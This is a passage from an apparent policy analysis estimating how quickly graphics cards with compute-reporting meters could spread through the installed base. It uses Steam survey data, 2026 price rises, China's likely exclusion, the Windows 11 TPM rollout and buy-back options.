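Valve does not publish the size of its sample or how it chooses participants. The RTX 5070's share rose from 2.87% to 9.42% in February 2026. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is the world's most popular gaming GPU* (2026) suggests the Chinese New Year holiday and internet cafés may have skewed the sample. Conina's forum thread describes a similar surge in Korean PCs in 2025. Averaging over several months would remove most of this noise.

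Other errors don't average out. The survey covers only people who use Steam, who probably replace their cards sooner than people who rarely play. It also omits GPU models with very small shares, many of them old, and Bulatov could not establish what at least 12% of the surveyed PCs supported. These three gaps probably make the fleet look newer than it is, so 7.2 years is better taken as a minimum for reaching 90%. The survey is also likely to miss cards used only for AI, since nobody needs Steam on a rack of RTX 4090s training models in a warehouse.

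A new feature also spreads more slowly if makers leave it out of cheaper cards. Nvidia introduced tensor cores on GeForce cards in 2018 but then launched the GTX 16 series without them. By November 2025, 90% of Nvidia GPUs on Steam were from that generation or later, but only 80% had tensor cores. Club386's *Over a fifth of PC gamers use GPUs with no ray tracing* calculates from the October 2025 survey that more than a fifth of gamers still had neither ray-tracing nor AI hardware.

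Old designs can even return to sale. Tom's Hardware's *Legacy Nvidia RTX 3060 12GB returns to retail* (2026) found new stock of a card launched in 2021 on sale for about $340. A reporting rule would therefore have to cover every new card sold after a certain date, including old designs, or makers could keep selling cards without a meter for years.

### Weighting by computing power

A regulator concerned about AI might care more about how much computing power can report than how many cards can. New cards are faster, so they make up a larger share of the computing power than of the cards. If cards improve by a fraction g each year, one sold a years ago has (1 + g)^−a times the speed of a new one. Weighting each card by its speed changes the formula to

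1 − exp(−(1/L + ln(1 + g))t).

| Mean life | Half the cards | 90% of cards | Half the computing power, g = 10% | 90%, g = 10% | Half the computing power, g = 25% | 90%, g = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.8 years | 9.2 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 11.5 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 7 years | 4.9 years | 16.1 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

The cards most people buy have improved by less than 25% a year, though a rate that high would make a large difference. From the RTX 3070 in 2020 to the RTX 5070 in 2025, dense 16-bit speed rose from 41 to 62 teraFLOP/s, or about 10% a year. The most expensive cards improved faster, from 71 teraFLOP/s for the RTX 3090 in 2020 to 210 for the RTX 5090, or 28% a year. But about two-thirds of that gain came with the RTX 4090, and speed rose only 11% a year from the RTX 4090 to the 5090.

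At 10% a year, applying the same weights to the card ages in the Steam data puts half the computing power in new cards after about 2.9 years, only about eight months before new cards make up half of the cards in use.

### What the 2026 price rises could do

Graphics cards have become much more expensive because AI data centres are buying so much of the world's memory. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35% rise in the three months to the end of October. In a ten-country survey reported in UNIAN's *Геймери залишаться без ПК*, cards cost on average 44% more than their recommended launch prices. The cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States was $9,400.

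The price rises seem to have sped up replacement at first. Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million desktop cards in the second quarter of 2026, the most since early 2022, which Peddie attributes to people buying before prices rose further. Shipments fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter, when they normally grow. ITHome's *JPR 报告 2026Q3 全球桌面独显出货量* (2026) lists the earlier purchases, high prices and a lack of new models among the reasons. Combined shipments of separate GPUs for desktops and laptops were 11% lower than a year earlier, according to ITHome's *JPR 数据：全球 PC GPU 出货量 2026Q3 环比下降 3.6%、同比下降 5.0%* (2026).

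JPR now expects desktop card sales to fall to 33.6 million in 2028, a quarter below 2025. If the number of cards in use stayed the same, owners would have to keep each one a third longer. New cards would then make up half of those in use after about 4.8 years instead of 3.6, and 90% after 9.6 instead of 7.2. But some owners might give up their cards and play on a console or on the graphics built into a laptop's processor, which would leave fewer cards in use without making them older on average.

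Few of these purchases would fall in the years that matter for a reporting rule. The first reporting cards are unlikely to arrive before 2029, and forecasts of when memory will become cheaper range from mid-2027 to 2030, according to UNIAN's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026). A return to normal prices around 2029 might help, because people who had put off an upgrade would then buy a reporting card.

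### The cards that cannot report

Most owners are not training a forbidden model, but someone who is could seek out cards without a meter, so the number of those cards matters as well as their share. In the simple model, half of the old cards still work 3.5 years after the change. With 200 million cards in use, that would be 100 million without a meter. At the faster pace seen on Steam, about 20 million would remain after 7.2 years and nearly 4 million after 9.5 years.

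Anyone hiding a training run would look for unmetered cards. If they always found them, a regulator would get no reports from these people even with 90% of the fleet covered. Coverage helps only to the extent that it makes unmetered cards scarce, expensive or slow.

Cards without a meter would fall behind new ones only gradually. If new cards improve by 10% a year, one sold five years after the change would be 1.6 times as fast as the last card without a meter. A buyer would then need about 1,600 old cards to match 1,000 new ones. The old cards might not use much more electricity in total, because the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090 deliver almost the same training speed per watt.

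Unmetered cards would also take years to become scarce, because each person who upgrades to a metered card has an unmetered one to sell. The used market would be fullest just after the change. If buyers came to prefer unmetered cards, prices for those cards would rise and owners would maintain them for longer. In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that stricter emission standards for new cars had a similar effect, leading people to keep their old ones.

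A deadline would also encourage stockpiling. Quarterly shipments of desktop cards rose 27% to 11.6 million before new US tariffs in 2025 (Peddie, 2025, *Q2’25 PC graphics add-in board shipments increased 27.0% from last quarter*). HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Discrete GPU Market Share Surges To 94%* describes the wider rise in GPU shipments that quarter as a sign of panic buying. If people bought an extra three months' worth of cards before a reporting rule took effect, and that many fewer afterwards, the halfway point would come about three months later.

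Three months matters little for the fleet as a whole, but stockpiling could matter a great deal for a hidden cluster. Nobody would notice 10,000 cards in the sales figures, because they would be less than 0.1% of the extra purchases, and the buyer could store them or start using them at once. Export investigators already have trouble tracing much smaller purchases made for cash.

The rule would also never cover some cards. If only a fraction c of new cards have a meter, the share of the fleet with one is c × (1 − exp(−t/L)), which never exceeds c. Nvidia, AMD and Intel supply practically all desktop cards, so a US law that applied to everything they sell could cover almost the whole market. But China's reaction to the alleged tracking functions in the H20 suggests that it would not accept cards with meters. About 22% of surveyed Steam users have Simplified Chinese as their language, a rough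 guide to China's share of gaming PCs. If none of the cards in China's gaming PCs had a meter, the worldwide halfway point would move from 3.5 years to 5.1, and coverage would never pass 78%.

### The security chip in Windows 11

Microsoft's Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires version 2.0 of the Trusted Platform Module, the security chip described earlier. Five years later, in November 2026, 73% of surveyed Steam PCs ran Windows 11 and 20% still ran Windows 10.

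The model with L = 5 predicts 64% after five years, so Windows 11 spread a little faster than hardware replacement alone would allow. It had a large head start because Microsoft had required the chip in most new Windows PCs since July 2016, and many owners could upgrade their existing PCs for free. The survey shows which version of Windows people run, but not whether they have the chip. Some Windows 10 PCs have it, and a few people have installed Windows 11 on PCs without it.

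Microsoft also pressured owners by ending free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, though many could get security updates for longer. Gartner (2026), a market research company, estimated that worldwide PC shipments grew 9.1% that year to more than 270 million, partly because of Windows 11 upgrades. Manufacturers and shops were also stocking up before memory prices rose, so the deadline accounts for only part of the 23 million extra PCs.

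Many people kept using Windows 10 after that deadline. *November Steam survey* (Thubron, 2025) puts its share at 29% one month after free support ended, and it took another year to fall to 20%. Those users had a reason to switch, because an unsupported system becomes less secure. An unmetered graphics card would do everything a new one did except report on its owner, so its owner would have no such reason to replace it.

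### The whole delay

The table combines the three dates of first sale with the pace of replacement seen on Steam. That pace allows for a slow launch, because it is measured from the day the first card of each generation went on sale. The slow case assumes owners keep their cards a third longer, as they might if sales stayed at JPR's forecast for 2028. Figures in brackets are years after a decision in July 2027, and the estimates for computing power assume cards improve by 10% a year.

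| | Optimistic | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reporting card on sale | Early 2029 | Late 2031 | Late 2035 |
| Half the computing power can report | 2031 (4) | 2034 (7) | 2039 (12) |
| Half the cards can report | 2032 (5) | 2035 (8) | 2040 (13) |
| 90% of the cards can report | 2036 (9) | 2038 (11) | 2045 (18) |

These dates assume that the rule covers all new cards worldwide. If it excluded China, coverage in the middle case would never reach 90%. If Nvidia missed the 2031 generation in the middle case and waited for the next, every later date in that column would be about two years later. If cards outside Steam last as long as the simple model suggests, the middle case would reach 90% coverage in 2043 instead of 2038.

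Replacing existing cards accounts for almost half of the eight years in the middle case and most of the delay in the optimistic case. Faster engineering would not shorten the time replacement takes. Even if half the cards could report in 2032, a regulator might not be able to trust their reports, because the early cards would rely on adapted counters.

### Buying back or restricting old cards

A government could shorten the wait by paying people to hand in their old cards. In the simple model with L = 5, a buy-back that removed old cards at a rate of 20% a year, on top of normal retirement, would double the speed of replacement. Half the cards would then have a meter after 1.7 years and 90% after 5.8 years.

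If there were 200 million old cards, the programme would eventually buy about half of them, which would cost $30 billion at $300 each. It would buy about 33 million in its first year, almost as many as JPR expects makers to sell in 2028. Most sellers would want a new card, so makers would have to roughly double their output, which they could not do during a memory shortage.

Restricting the buy-back to cards with at least 24 GB of memory would make more sense, since these are the most useful for AI. There may be 5 to 10 million of them. Owners would want much more than $300 per card, and at $3,000 each, buying them all would cost $15 billion to $30 billion, at least half the cost of the broad programme. Owners with something to hide would also be the last to sell, so a buy-back would mainly make it harder for them to find more cards.

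Nvidia could pressure gamers, but not people training models, by ending driver support for cards without a meter. Bulatov notes that the company recently stopped regular updates for the GTX 10 series and other old GPUs. If a government banned the use of unmetered cards 3.6 years after the first metered one went on sale, half of all owners would have to replace a working card. Waiting 7.2 years would reduce that to a tenth of owners, or about 20 million cards, but police would still have no practical way to find the unmetered cards people kept.

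A limit on trade would be easier to enforce than a limit on use. Online marketplaces and dealers could record anyone who bought more than, say, 20 used cards with 24 GB of memory or more. Hardly any gamers would buy that many. To assemble a cluster of 1,000 cards without being recorded, someone would need at least 50 buyers, or private sellers who kept no records.
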